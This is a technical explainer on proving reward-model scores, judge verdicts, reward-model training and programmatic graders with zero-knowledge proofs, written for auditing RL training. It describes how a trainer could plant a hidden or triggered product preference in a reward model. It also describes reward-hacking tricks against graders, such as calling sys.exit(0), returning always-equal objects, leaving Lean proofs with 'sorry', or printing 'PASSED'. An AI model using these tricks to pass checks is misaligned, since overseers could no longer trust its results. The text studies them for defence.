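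Proving time grows more slowly than the reward model's size and, at first, more slowly than the text's length. The 3B model has 63% fewer weights than the 8B model, but its proof at 512 tokens takes only 40% less time. For the 1B model, a text four times as long takes 1.9 times as long to prove, because some of the work happens once per proof regardless of length. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 processor threads. Proving 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the small version and 526 seconds for a version with six times as many weights. Going from 4 to 32 tokens, or eight times as many, multiplied the time by only about 1.8.

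This saving disappears for long texts, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Solberg's system, proving one text of 16,384 tokens takes 397.5 seconds, while proving four texts of 4,096 tokens in a single proof takes 253 seconds. A text of 32,000 tokens did not fit in the 96 GB of memory on Solberg's graphics processor. This is a problem when scoring responses from models trained to reason, because those responses can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

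Proofs for different responses are independent, so adding machines shortens the wait without changing the total machine time. 100 machines like the one Liao and colleagues used would prove a million scores from an 8B reward model in 24 days, and 1,000 machines would do it in under two and a half days.

### Faster proof systems

Other provers for language models are much faster than this one. *zkLLM* (2024) extended proofs to models of a practical size, using a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) produced proofs for the far smaller GPT-2 without a graphics processor.

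The fastest published systems date from 2026. They include Solberg's prover, Sable, and Anthropic's FlashProve, which proves a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. The figures below for zkLLM, zkGPT and FlashProve come from Solberg.

| System | Weights | Text | Hardware | Proving time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13B | 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 803 s | One pass, with approximated non-linear functions |
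| zkGPT | 0.124B | Not stated | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | One GPT-2 inference |
| Liao and colleagues | 8B | 512 tokens | One A100, 192-core processor | 206.1 s | Hidden states to reward |
| FlashProve | 400.7B, of which 16.2B per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 223 s for all 24 | Whole model, one next token per text |
| Solberg, dense model | 32.5B | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | Whole model, every generated token |
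| Solberg, mixture of experts | 30.5B, of which 3.3B per token | 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | Whole model, every generated token |

To compare these results, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights each token uses. The result is 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on the dense model, and about 50 for the 8B reward model. Newer hardware and longer texts, which spread the fixed work over more tokens, explain part of the gap. Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights, but FlashProve hides them and is about as fast.

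A mixture-of-experts model saves less in a proof than in ordinary use, because the prover still has to handle attention and commit to all the weights. Solberg's example uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but its proof takes 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for a dense model of similar size from the same family. Putting four texts in one proof reduces the time to about 45 seconds per text.

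Several other published figures cover less than a whole model or come with less evidence. *zkLLMPoT* gives 131 seconds for a 13B model at 512 tokens, but this covers only the main operators. *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete Transformer layers only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2, whose smallest version is 768 wide. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for an 8B model on one processor core but doesn't describe the experimental setup. noze also covers Attestable, a company that announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical. Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and limits texts to 16,000 tokens for now.

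*FlashProve-Next*, an independent researcher's project and not a new version of Anthropic's system, aims to prove responses from unmodified servers, including those that compute in floating point. Its proof for a 0.6-billion-weight model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, almost five times as long as Solberg's proof for a model with more than fifty times as many weights.

FlashProve proves 24 texts in 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per text. At that speed, proving a training run of a million texts would take about 2,600 hours on one H100, or roughly a day on a hundred. That is less than a twentieth of the time for the 8B reward model, even though the texts are twice as long and each token uses twice as many weights. Nobody has published such a measurement for a reward model, but adapting FlashProve to one looks like a modest change, because a reward model differs from a text generator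 mainly in its final layer.

Each system can keep the weights private for only a limited number of scores. FlashProve's commitment hides them for at most 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million scores at 24 texts per batch. Sable, at four texts per proof, would need 250,000 proofs for a million scores, but about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights.

### Judges that write their verdicts

Many rewards now come from a judge, a language model that writes its assessment of a response. Ordinary software then extracts the score from the text.

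A generative reward model describes the strengths and faults of a response, then gives a score or chooses between two responses. A rubric grader also receives a list of criteria. If the prompt asks why leaves look green, the rubric might give 3 points for naming chlorophyll, 2 for saying that it absorbs red and blue light, and 1 for staying under 100 words. A response that explains the chemistry correctly in 140 words earns 5 points out of 6, or 0.83. A model-based answer checker only decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer when the wording differs, as with "half the time" and 0.5.

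Large developers use written verdicts in training, according to their technical reports from 2025. For Qwen3, Alibaba asked a 72-billion-weight model to score responses against reference answers. For V3.2, DeepSeek used a generative reward model with a separate rubric for each prompt, and Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 compare its own responses using rubrics. These examples don't show what share of the developers' rewards comes from written verdicts.

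Liao and colleagues mention judges as a possible extension of their system, but did not build or measure one. The scoring rule R would have to include the judge's weights, the judging prompt, the method for choosing each token, the stopping rule, the code that reads the score, and the number of verdicts per response.

The judging prompt surrounds the response with instructions, and a small change to those instructions can shift every score. A trainer could add "give the benefit of the doubt" and raise the rewards without changing the weights. The trainer therefore has to commit to the prompt's template in advance, and the proof must show that the judge's input was that template with the committed question, rubric and response in the right places. This requires the link between text and hidden states that the reward-model prototype lacks.

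Even with that link, a response might contain a sentence that causes the judge to give it full marks. The proof would still be valid, because the judge did produce that verdict.

### Checking a verdict in one pass

A judge writes its verdict one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Checking the finished verdict takes only one pass, because the trainer can put the judging prompt, the response and the verdict through the model together. Each token attends only to earlier ones, so this pass gives the same prediction at every position as step-by-step writing did, and the proof compares each prediction with the token that follows.

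The two match exactly only in integer arithmetic, which Sable uses throughout. With floating-point rounding, a tiny difference between them could change which token comes first.

Suppose the judging prompt and the question take up 596 tokens, the response 3,000 and the verdict 500, for a total of 4,096. The predictions at positions 3,596 through 4,095 must then give the verdict's 500 tokens. If the judge always writes its most likely token, the proof has to show for each one that no other token in the vocabulary scored higher. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so this takes about 76 million comparisons. They add little to the proof, which already makes about 108 billion lookups.

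Solberg's 32.5B model takes 92.5 seconds to prove a text of this length. The measured runs generated only 16 tokens each, but Solberg reports that the time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of the text the model wrote. The 500-token verdict accounts for about 11 of those seconds, and the response being judged accounts for most of the rest. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 72B judge like the one in the Qwen3 report would take a little over twice as long.

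The judge itself would need about 19 seconds to write the verdict if it handled one request at a time, but servers normally handle many together. When Solberg's serving engine handles 32 requests of about this size together, it uses 2.4 seconds of processor time for each, so the proof takes about 40 times as long as the judging.

Proving each token separately would be far slower, since 500 proofs of about 90 seconds each would take more than 12 hours. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a way to check a model's output with less computation, estimates that a proof for a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to generate and 18 days to validate. These figures match zkLLM's timings multiplied by 2,000. The one-time commitment to the weights takes 986 seconds in zkLLM, which becomes 22.8 days, and the proof of a whole text takes 803 seconds, which becomes 18.6 days. If the estimate was calculated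 this way, it counts the same work 2,000 times.

For a million verdicts of the size in this example, Sable would take about 25,700 hours on one graphics processor, or about $64,000 at the price Solberg quotes of $2.50 an hour. Putting four texts in each proof reduces the cost to about $44,000.

### Random seeds and loose checks

Many judges choose their tokens partly at random, so the proof must cover the random numbers too. Suppose the judge gives "pass" a probability of 0.6, "fail" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. The software lays these probabilities end to end and draws a number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.72 falls between 0.6 and 0.9, so the judge writes "fail". The trainer must prove that the number came from the declared seed and fell in the interval for the chosen token. In Solberg's tests, random sampling made no measurable difference to the proving time.

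The choice of seed matters much more. If a response has a 30% chance of passing, a trainer who tries ten seeds has a 97% chance of finding one that passes it. Solberg's system derives the seed from a number that the client supplies. In training, the auditor could supply that number after the trainer has committed to a batch of responses. Deriving the seed from the commitments alone would be unsafe, because each commitment contains a random number that the trainer chooses and could keep changing until it got the verdict it wanted.

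FlashProve offers weaker guarantees for written verdicts. By default, it proves only the most likely next token, which is enough for a judge that answers "yes" or "no" in a single token. It can also check every token of a longer reply, but with a looser test that a token can pass without being the model's top choice. If the test allowed two choices at 20 positions in a verdict, the trainer could choose among about a million texts.

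FlashProve also accepts a reply that stops early as valid. A trainer could therefore cut off a verdict after "the final answer is correct" and before "but the derivation divides by zero". Sable prevents this by also proving the stopping rule.

### Reading the score and combining votes

A program still has to turn the verdict's text into a number, for example by finding the last line that begins with "Score:" and converting what follows. The trainer must also declare what happens if there is no such line. A rule that gives the response a score of 0 is easy to check. If the rule is to run the judge again, the proof has to cover the failed verdict too. Otherwise, the trainer could discard an unwelcome verdict by claiming that it was unreadable.

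An auditor who is allowed to read the verdict can run this program themselves, so it needs no proof. If the verdict is secret, a strict format makes the proof much simpler. For example, if the final token must be a digit from 0 to 9, the proof only has to cover looking up one token in a table of ten rewards. If the program accepts "8/10", "eight out of ten" and "80%", the proof has to cover ordinary text-processing code.

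Trainers can reduce the randomness in a judge's scores by asking for several verdicts and averaging them. Each verdict needs its own seed, and R must fix the number of verdicts so that the trainer can't leave out the low ones. Four verdicts of the size in the example fit in one Sable proof, which takes 253 seconds. Eight would need two proofs, so proving eight verdicts for each of a million responses would take about 141,000 hours and cost about $350,000.

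Much of that work is repetition, since all eight verdicts begin with the same 3,596 tokens. A prover that could process those tokens only once would handle 7,596 tokens in total instead of 32,768. At Sable's speed for a single text, that would take about 170 seconds instead of 506, although nobody has measured such a proof. A rubric grader that makes a separate request for each criterion also repeats the response in each request. Asking for all the criteria in one verdict avoids this repetition but may change the scores.

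### When the proved judge writes something else

Sable's integer model is a different judge from the original, just as the fixed-point reward model is a different scorer. On encyclopaedia text, the integer version of the 32.5B model predicts the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. At that rate, their outputs would usually diverge within the first ten tokens. They would probably agree for longer in a real verdict, where many words are predictable, but 500 identical tokens are unlikely.

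Different wording does not necessarily change the score. Solberg also tested the models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, which, like verdicts, require a chain of written reasoning. The integer version of the 32.5B model answered 88.0% correctly, compared with 88.6% for the original, and the integer version of Qwen3-32B answered 92.2% correctly, compared with 93.9%. The integer version of Qwen3-32B missed 54 problems that the original solved and solved 31 that the original missed, so the conversion changed the outcome for 6.4% of the problems.

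The conversion also changed how Qwen3-32B wrote. The integer version began 527 of its answers in a rambling, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A similar change in a judge could lengthen its verdicts or make them end in ways the score-reading program doesn't recognise. A trainer would therefore need to test the integer judge on complete verdicts before committing to it, and measure how often the program fails to find a score.

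## How can a reward model's own training be documented?

A proof of a reward model's score shows that the score came from the committed weights, but not how the trainer produced those weights. Suppose a company that sells a cloud service called Northwind trains its reward model to score responses higher when they recommend Northwind, then commits to the model as a measure of helpfulness. The policy learns to recommend Northwind, but the auditor finds nothing wrong because the model computes every score correctly and every proof is valid.

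The commitment stops the company from changing the model later, but it doesn't rule out a preference that was there from the start. Showing the auditor the weights would not settle whether the model has such a preference, because nobody can reliably detect one by inspecting billions of numbers. The auditor needs evidence about how the trainer produced the model, or about how the model behaves on texts the auditor picks.

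### How preferences become points

A trainer usually builds a reward model from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a rater preferred. The standard training method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for contests between two options. If the preferred response scores s₁ and the other scores s₂, the formula turns the gap into a probability that the preferred response wins:

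P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

The loss for the pair is −ln P. With scores of 2 and 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a batch of pairs, which tends to raise s₁ and lower s₂. The strength of this push is 1 − P, which is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one.

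The formula also determines how many points biased labels add to a score. Suppose that in pairs of equally good responses, the one that recommends Northwind wins 90% of the time. The average loss is lowest when P is 0.9, which requires a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. The reward model therefore learns to add about 2.2 points for recommending Northwind, just as it learns to add points for clear writing.

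### What the record must link

The separate commitment that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for the reward model's training run covers only what exists before training starts. A proof of a score uses a different commitment, the one to the final weights. Unless something links the two, a trainer could document one model and score responses with another. A useful record covers at least the following:

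- The base checkpoint, meaning the weights that training started from. Most reward models start from an existing language model and inherit whatever it has learned.
- The preference dataset, including the labels and any filtering. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, propose a manifest that also fixes the data's sources and licences, and counters that limit how much each source contributes in each pass through the data. Without such limits, a trainer could declare 80,000 pairs and spend most of the training on 200 of them.
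- The training code. Swapping s₁ and s₂ in the loss function would teach the model to prefer the worse responses without changing a single label.
- The settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes, the numerical precision and the random seed that decides which pairs go into which batch.
- The final weights, under the same commitment that the score proofs use. If the trainer converts the weights to fixed-point numbers after training, the record must cover the conversion too.

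An auditor can follow these links backwards from the policy:

policy's specification → reward model's final weights → reward model's training record → base checkpoint → base model's training record → random initial weights

In practice the chain often stops at the base checkpoint. If the base is a public model from another developer, the auditor can compare its fingerprint with the published one, but may have no record of how the developer trained it. Even so, if the developer published the weights before the trainer's project began, the trainer can't have tailored them to the project. If the trainer made the base model itself, the chain could continue back to the random numbers that pre-training started from, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving that part would cost far more.

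The training record also links to the preference data. If another language model chose the preferred responses, that model needs its own record of its weights, prompt and base checkpoint. If people chose them, the chain of records ends with their signatures, and no proof can show that their labels were sincere.

### Proving every training step

The strongest evidence for the middle of the chain is a proof of training that covers every step from the base checkpoint to the final weights. Proving training takes more work than proving a score, because each training step includes calculating how every trainable weight affected the loss.

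Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W to get Y. During training, the software computes the gradient G, a matrix that records how the loss changes with each entry of Y. It then computes XᵀG to determine how to change W, and GWᵀ to pass the gradient back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes three matrix products, while running the layer takes one. The sumcheck protocol can handle all three, but the proof must also cover how the gradient passes back through the activation functions.

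Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, showed how to do this for ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. For each input z, the trainer supplies its absolute value m and a bit b, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The trainer then proves three equations:

z = m(2b − 1),  output = m · b,  signal passed back = b · signal received

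If z is −3, then m is 3 and b is 0, so the output is 0 and no signal passes back. If z is 5, the output is 5 and the signal passes back unchanged. Further checks must ensure that b is either 0 or 1 and that m isn't negative.

The trainer commits to these values at every layer and step, so it can prove similar operations from many layers and steps together, in any order. Sun and colleagues report that proving each update took less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 small images.

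Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), also combines the training steps into one proof. Each new proof covers the current step and confirms that the proof of the previous steps was valid (*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, 2023). The auditor therefore receives one proof whose size does not depend on the number of steps.

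According to *zkLLMPoT*, Kaizen takes 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) to prove one step for the image classifier VGG-11, and the proof is 1.63 MB and takes 0.13 seconds to check. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that this was a simplified VGG-11 with 10 million weights, and uses batches of 16 images for its comparison. Kaizen is much slower than zkDL on a network of about the same size, but the networks differ and zkDL's figure doesn't include joining the steps in this way. An 8B reward model has about 800 times as many weights as either network.

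### Low-rank training of a language model

The closest measurement for a reward model comes from *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different paper from the one on proving reward-model scores. *VeriLoRA* proves LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a way to train a language model further with fewer computing resources. The trainer freezes a weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and A and B are 8 numbers wide, W contains about 17 million weights, while A and B together contain only 65,536.

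Freezing W removes the XᵀG product for that matrix, but the signal still has to travel back through the network. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. On one A100, a step takes 122 seconds for a 3B model and 249 seconds for the 13B model OPT-13B, and checking takes under four seconds. An ordinary step for the 3B model takes 0.89 seconds, so the proof takes about 137 times as long. (The paper describes the slowdown as about three orders of magnitude, which these figures don't support.)

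Suppose a trainer has 80,000 preference pairs and uses batches of 64. One pass through the data is 1,250 steps, which would take 3.6 days at 249 seconds per step. That is an underestimate, because the batches in VeriLoRA's measurements contained one text each. A batch of 64 pairs contains 128 texts, since the reward model has to score both responses in every pair.

Proving the 160,000 texts at 249 seconds each would take about 11,100 hours, or 15 months, on one A100. The trainer could save the weights after each step and prove the steps in parallel, which would cut the time to about five days on 100 processors. Proving all the texts in a batch together would probably save some work, but Liao, Wang and colleagues did not measure larger batches.

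The commitments could add a lot to this. For OPT-13B they take another 554 seconds. The 2026 version of the paper describes them as commitments to the model's weights, most of which stay frozen, so the trainer could reuse them. The earlier version, *zkLoRA* (2025), describes them as commitments to intermediate results, which differ for every text. If the trainer had to redo all the commitments for each text, the run would take about 35,700 hours.

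Even the higher figure is less than the 57,000 hours that the prover described earlier would take to prove a million scores from an 8B reward model. The trainer also has to prove the reward model's training only once, and can then use the model in several training runs. For a trainer who already intends to prove every score, proving the reward model's training would add a substantial but not unreasonable amount of computation.

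Nobody has yet adapted VeriLoRA to preference pairs. VeriLoRA's loss function measures how well a model predicts text, and the protocol in *zkLoRA* adds low-rank updates only to the matrices that produce V in the attention step. A reward model would need the Bradley–Terry loss and a trainable scalar head. The Bradley–Terry loss needs little extra work because it depends on only two scores per pair, and a lookup table can supply the exponential.

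Rounding could cause more trouble because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences between fixed-point and ordinary training can build up over 1,250 steps. The trainer would have to run the fixed-point version from the start and check that it produces a good reward model. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%. They also report proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for texts of 2,048 tokens, much faster than VeriLoRA, but these figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

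A valid proof of training would rule out undeclared data, a changed loss function and a secret extra round of training. But if the biased labels were in the committed dataset, the declared procedure would produce the Northwind preference and the proof would still be valid, so the auditor also has to look at the data.

### Linking the model to a signed dataset

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) requires less computation because it does not prove the individual training steps. An authority signs a description of an approved dataset, the trainer commits to the model's weights, and a zero-knowledge proof binds the two without revealing either. In the paper's main example, hospital staff want to know that the answers they receive come from a model trained on the hospital's own records. For a reward model, the authority could be the company that collected the preference labels.

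As Namazi and colleagues note, a proof of training works equally well for data from any source, including pairs that the trainer wrote itself. A labelling company's signature would show that the pairs came from outside, which Kaizen and VeriLoRA do not show. The company could still have followed biased instructions from the trainer.

But the link between the data and the weights is weaker. Namazi and colleagues report proofs that take less than a second, and describe them as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. Exposure to approved data doesn't exclude exposure to other data. A trainer could use all 80,000 signed pairs and then add 400 of its own that favour Northwind, or use only the signed pairs but reverse the labels of those in which a competitor's product wins. In both cases the model has still learned from the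 approved dataset.

An auditor who trusts the base checkpoint could also ask for a limit on how far the reward model has moved from it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that the difference between two models is small, low-rank or confined to a few weights. Such a proof would catch a trainer who replaced most of the model while claiming a light adjustment. It is less useful against a hidden preference, because adding one may take only a small change. For example, if the final hidden state has a value of 4 along one direction whenever a response recommends Northwind, and 0 otherwise, adding 0.55 to the scalar head's weight along that direction produces the full 2.2-point bonus.

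### Testing the committed model

Another option is to ignore the training history and test the finished model. *zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, does this for language models in general. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss on a set of texts, and a range of acceptable results. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Finally, the trainer proves the model's result on those texts.

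The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens, the paper reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 seconds for a one-time commitment. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data and again cover only the main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

The paper's evidence that such a test can detect training also shows that the result depends heavily on which texts are used. In published results that the paper cites, further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on that kind of text from 1.32 to 0.99, but raised its loss on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. An auditor who tested the model only on biomedical text would have missed the increase.

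For a reward model, a more natural measure is ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the better response the higher score. *zkLLMPoT* does not include this test, but adding it looks simple. The auditor would supply pairs and label the better response in each, and the trainer would prove the model's scores for both responses. If the auditor is allowed to see the scores, it can calculate the accuracy itself.

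If the scores have to stay secret, the trainer can prove each comparison with a range check. In fixed-point arithmetic with a scale of 256, scores of 20 and 19 become 5,120 and 4,864. To show that the better response scored higher, the trainer proves that 5,120 − 4,864 − 1 = 255 lies in a permitted range of non-negative numbers. If the scores were reversed, the result would be −257, which wraps around to a huge number in the finite field and fails the check. A similar check covers the pairs the model ranks incorrectly, and the trainer reveals only the total. Replacing the output layer with a scalar head should hardly affect the proving time, since that layer accounts for at most 1.5% of it in the published measurements.

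A test with 500 pairs requires 1,000 scores. At 41 to 59 seconds each, the proofs would take 11 to 16 hours on one processor. The prover described earlier for reward-model scores, which has complete measurements, would need about 57 hours for an 8B model. If the model ranks 85% of the pairs correctly, the sampling error is about plus or minus three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a low-effort substitute or a reversed loss function. The auditor would need new pairs for each new model, because the trainer sees the test and could train the next model on it.

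Ranking accuracy alone might not reveal the Northwind preference, since few ordinary pairs involve cloud services. An auditor who suspects it can write pairs of responses that differ only in the product name. An unbiased model should give both versions nearly the same score, so a consistent gap of about two points would be noticeable after a handful of pairs. *zkLLMPoT* already supports a similar test for fairness, which compares a model's loss on two groups of texts.

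### Preferences that rarely appear

This kind of test works only if the auditor knows what to look for. A trainer could make the Northwind bonus depend on a trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the prompt. If the phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000, a random test of 500 pairs has about a 5% chance of including it. Even then, one wrong ranking would change the measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. If the phrase never appears in ordinary text, random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

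Inspecting the data is more promising if the trigger came from the preference pairs. Suppose 400 of the 80,000 pairs produced it. An auditor who opens 600 random pairs from the committed dataset has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 400, and would see three on average. The auditor would still have to recognise what was odd about them. The inspection also needs to be backed by a proof of training, since the trainer could otherwise show the auditor a clean dataset and train on a different one. If the trigger was already in the base checkpoint, neither the inspection nor the proof would reveal it.

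Auditing a reward model for one training run is easier than auditing it for every possible input, because the reward model can influence the policy only through the responses it scored. If a trigger has to appear in the prompt and none of the training prompts contain it, the trigger had no effect on that run. The auditor could therefore draw its tests from the run's committed prompts and responses.

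Triggers in the responses are harder to rule out at the start of training but may become easier to find later. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so a phrase that earns extra points can spread from a few responses to most of them. The auditor could take some of the highest-scoring responses from late in the run, remove phrases that have become more common, and ask the trainer to prove the new scores. A large drop after a change that shouldn't matter would be evidence of a hidden preference, though the test alone can't distinguish this from an accidental flaw in the reward model. Either one would have affected what the policy learned.

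## What do math graders and unit-test runners compute?

A programmatic verifier has no training history to document, and it is usually short enough for an auditor to read. If a math grader gave extra points for recommending Northwind, the auditor could find the line of code that did so. But a proof requires the grader to be a function, meaning that the same prompt and response always give the same reward. Many graders don't quite meet this requirement, because their results also depend on library versions, random numbers or how busy the machine is.

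### A math grader

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains a complete grader, which computes a reward in four steps:

1. Keep the last 300 characters of the response and discard the rest.
2. Find the last "Answer:" and take the text after it, up to the end of the line. If there isn't one, use the text "[INVALID]" instead.
3. Normalise the answer. The code keeps only what follows the last equals sign, deletes spaces and a list of words such as "inches", "dollars" and "students", and removes commas from whole numbers.
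4. Compare the result with the reference answer, normalised by the same rules. The reward is 1 if they match character for character and 0 otherwise.

If the reference answer is 1000, a response that ends with `Answer: x = 1,000 dollars` earns 1. If the reference is 77, `Answer: 77.` earns 0 because the rules don't remove the full stop. `Answer: $77$.` earns 1 because the dollar signs mark a formula and the code keeps only the first formula on the line. `Answer: $77$ or $76$` also earns 1 for the same reason.

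An optional strict mode reads only the last 100 characters, requires the answer in a LaTeX box, and skips the normalisation, so a boxed "1,000" is marked wrong when the reference answer is 1000. The trainer therefore has to commit to the grader's settings as well as its code.

Comparing text can't show that 0.5 equals 1/2. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used grading library, handles such cases by converting the model's answer and the reference answer into expressions for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It compares the expressions as text, then by structure, then numerically to a set precision, and also checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. For example, it accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} when the reference is {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4}.

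Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face chose this behavior because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the question.

### A unit-test runner

A unit-test runner executes code that the policy wrote. This code might loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, so the runner starts a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. It copies the code into the sandbox and runs it on each test. It then checks the program's exit status, a number that is 0 if the program ended normally, or compares the printed output with the expected output.

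Finally, the runner combines the results into a reward. Lambert describes two common rules. The first gives full credit only if every test passes, and the second gives partial credit in proportion to the tests passed. Suppose three tests check a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and the function fails only the last. It earns 0 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second.

Candidate code that runs in the same process as the tests can interfere with them. A candidate that calls `sys.exit(0)` ends the process with a success status of 0 before any test runs. A function can also return an object that Python treats as equal to everything, which passes `assert fib(10) == 55`. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, lists both tricks among those researchers have studied in test environments for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Running the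 candidate in a separate process and comparing its printed output blocks both tricks.

### A proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. The trainer gives the policy a formal statement, and the policy writes a proof of it. A very short example is

`theorem t (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

which states that adding 0 to a natural number leaves it unchanged. The word `rfl` tells Lean that both sides compute to the same value. Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands that search for the detailed steps. Lean converts the finished proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one.

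Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove the intended theorem. It only gives a warning when a proof is left unfinished with the placeholder `sorry`, and a response could also add a false axiom or prove an easier theorem under the same name. The reward program must therefore also compare the theorem with the committed statement and check which axioms the proof uses.

The formal statement can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, point out that Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the statement matches the intended problem. For example, if a translation error requires a number to be both above 5 and below 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about it, because no such number exists. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. They also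 cite a system that automatically translates answers into Lean before proving them. Its precision is 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

### Tasks that involve a whole repository

In many programming tasks, the policy must fix a bug or add a feature in an existing software project. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), such a task contains a written instruction, a container image (a snapshot of a machine with the project and its dependencies installed), a reference patch that makes the required change, and a set of hidden tests. It also specifies which tests must change from failing to passing and which must keep passing.

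*TestJack* (2026) lists the steps of one unit-test check. The runner resets the project, applies the model's patch, restores the original test file, runs the selected tests, and reads the results from their output. Because the runner restores the test file after applying the patch, the model gains nothing by editing that file. In a compiled language, the runner must also build the project before running the tests.

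Computing a single reward can involve a compiler, a package manager, hundreds of libraries and the project's whole test suite, all of which become part of R. Reading the results can also introduce errors, because the runner searches a log for test names and words such as "PASSED", which the patched code might be able to print.

### What the trainer must fix

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, describe correctness as "a versioned verifier contract", meaning that an answer is correct only relative to a particular version of a checker. To turn a checker into a function, the trainer has to fix at least the following:

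| | Math grader | Unit-test runner | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and settings | Extraction and normalisation rules, numerical precision | Runner code, sandbox, scoring rule | Lean version, permitted axioms |
| Libraries | SymPy and the parser | Interpreter or compiler, every installed package | Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics |
| Reference data | Reference answer | Tests and expected outputs | Formal statement |
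| Randomness | Seed for any check that tries random values | Seeds for the tests, the candidate code and the interpreter | Usually none |
| Limits | Text length, simplification steps | Instructions, memory, output length | Memory allocations, recursion depth |
| Failures and retries | Reward for an unreadable answer | Reward after a crash or an exceeded limit | Reward after an error |

The same answer can earn a different reward if part of the software setup is left unspecified. Math-Verify works with three versions of the ANTLR4 parsing library, and Hugging Face recommends always specifying which one. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of four math graders, reports that the behaviour differs between versions. By default, Python can also order the strings in a set differently each time it starts, so a candidate function that returns the first element of {"red", "green"} may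 pass a test in one run and fail it in the next.

Fixing the random seed makes a test's result repeatable but also makes the test easier to cheat. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a patch that recognised the seeds in the tests and returned answers from a prepared table. The auditor could prevent this by supplying the seed after the trainer has committed to the responses, as with a judge's random choices.

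### Why a time limit needs to count instructions

Most runners stop a program after a set number of seconds. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, for example, lists a five-second limit for checking a math answer, with one retry if the system itself fails. The elapsed time depends on the processor and the machine's other work, which don't appear in the prompt or the response. A solution that takes 4.9 seconds on an idle machine may therefore exceed the limit on a busy one.

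A proof of computation shows which instructions a program executed, but not how long they took. A trusted clock could sign the start and end times, but the trainer could still slow the machine down to make an unwanted response time out. Retries also give the trainer some control over the result. If a check finishes in time on half its runs, one retry raises the chance of a pass from 50% to 75%, and unlimited retries make a pass almost certain.

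An instruction limit solves this problem. A single-threaded program with fixed inputs runs the same number of instructions every time, so "stop after 15 billion instructions" can be part of R. Lean's standard limit works similarly, counting memory allocations instead of seconds.

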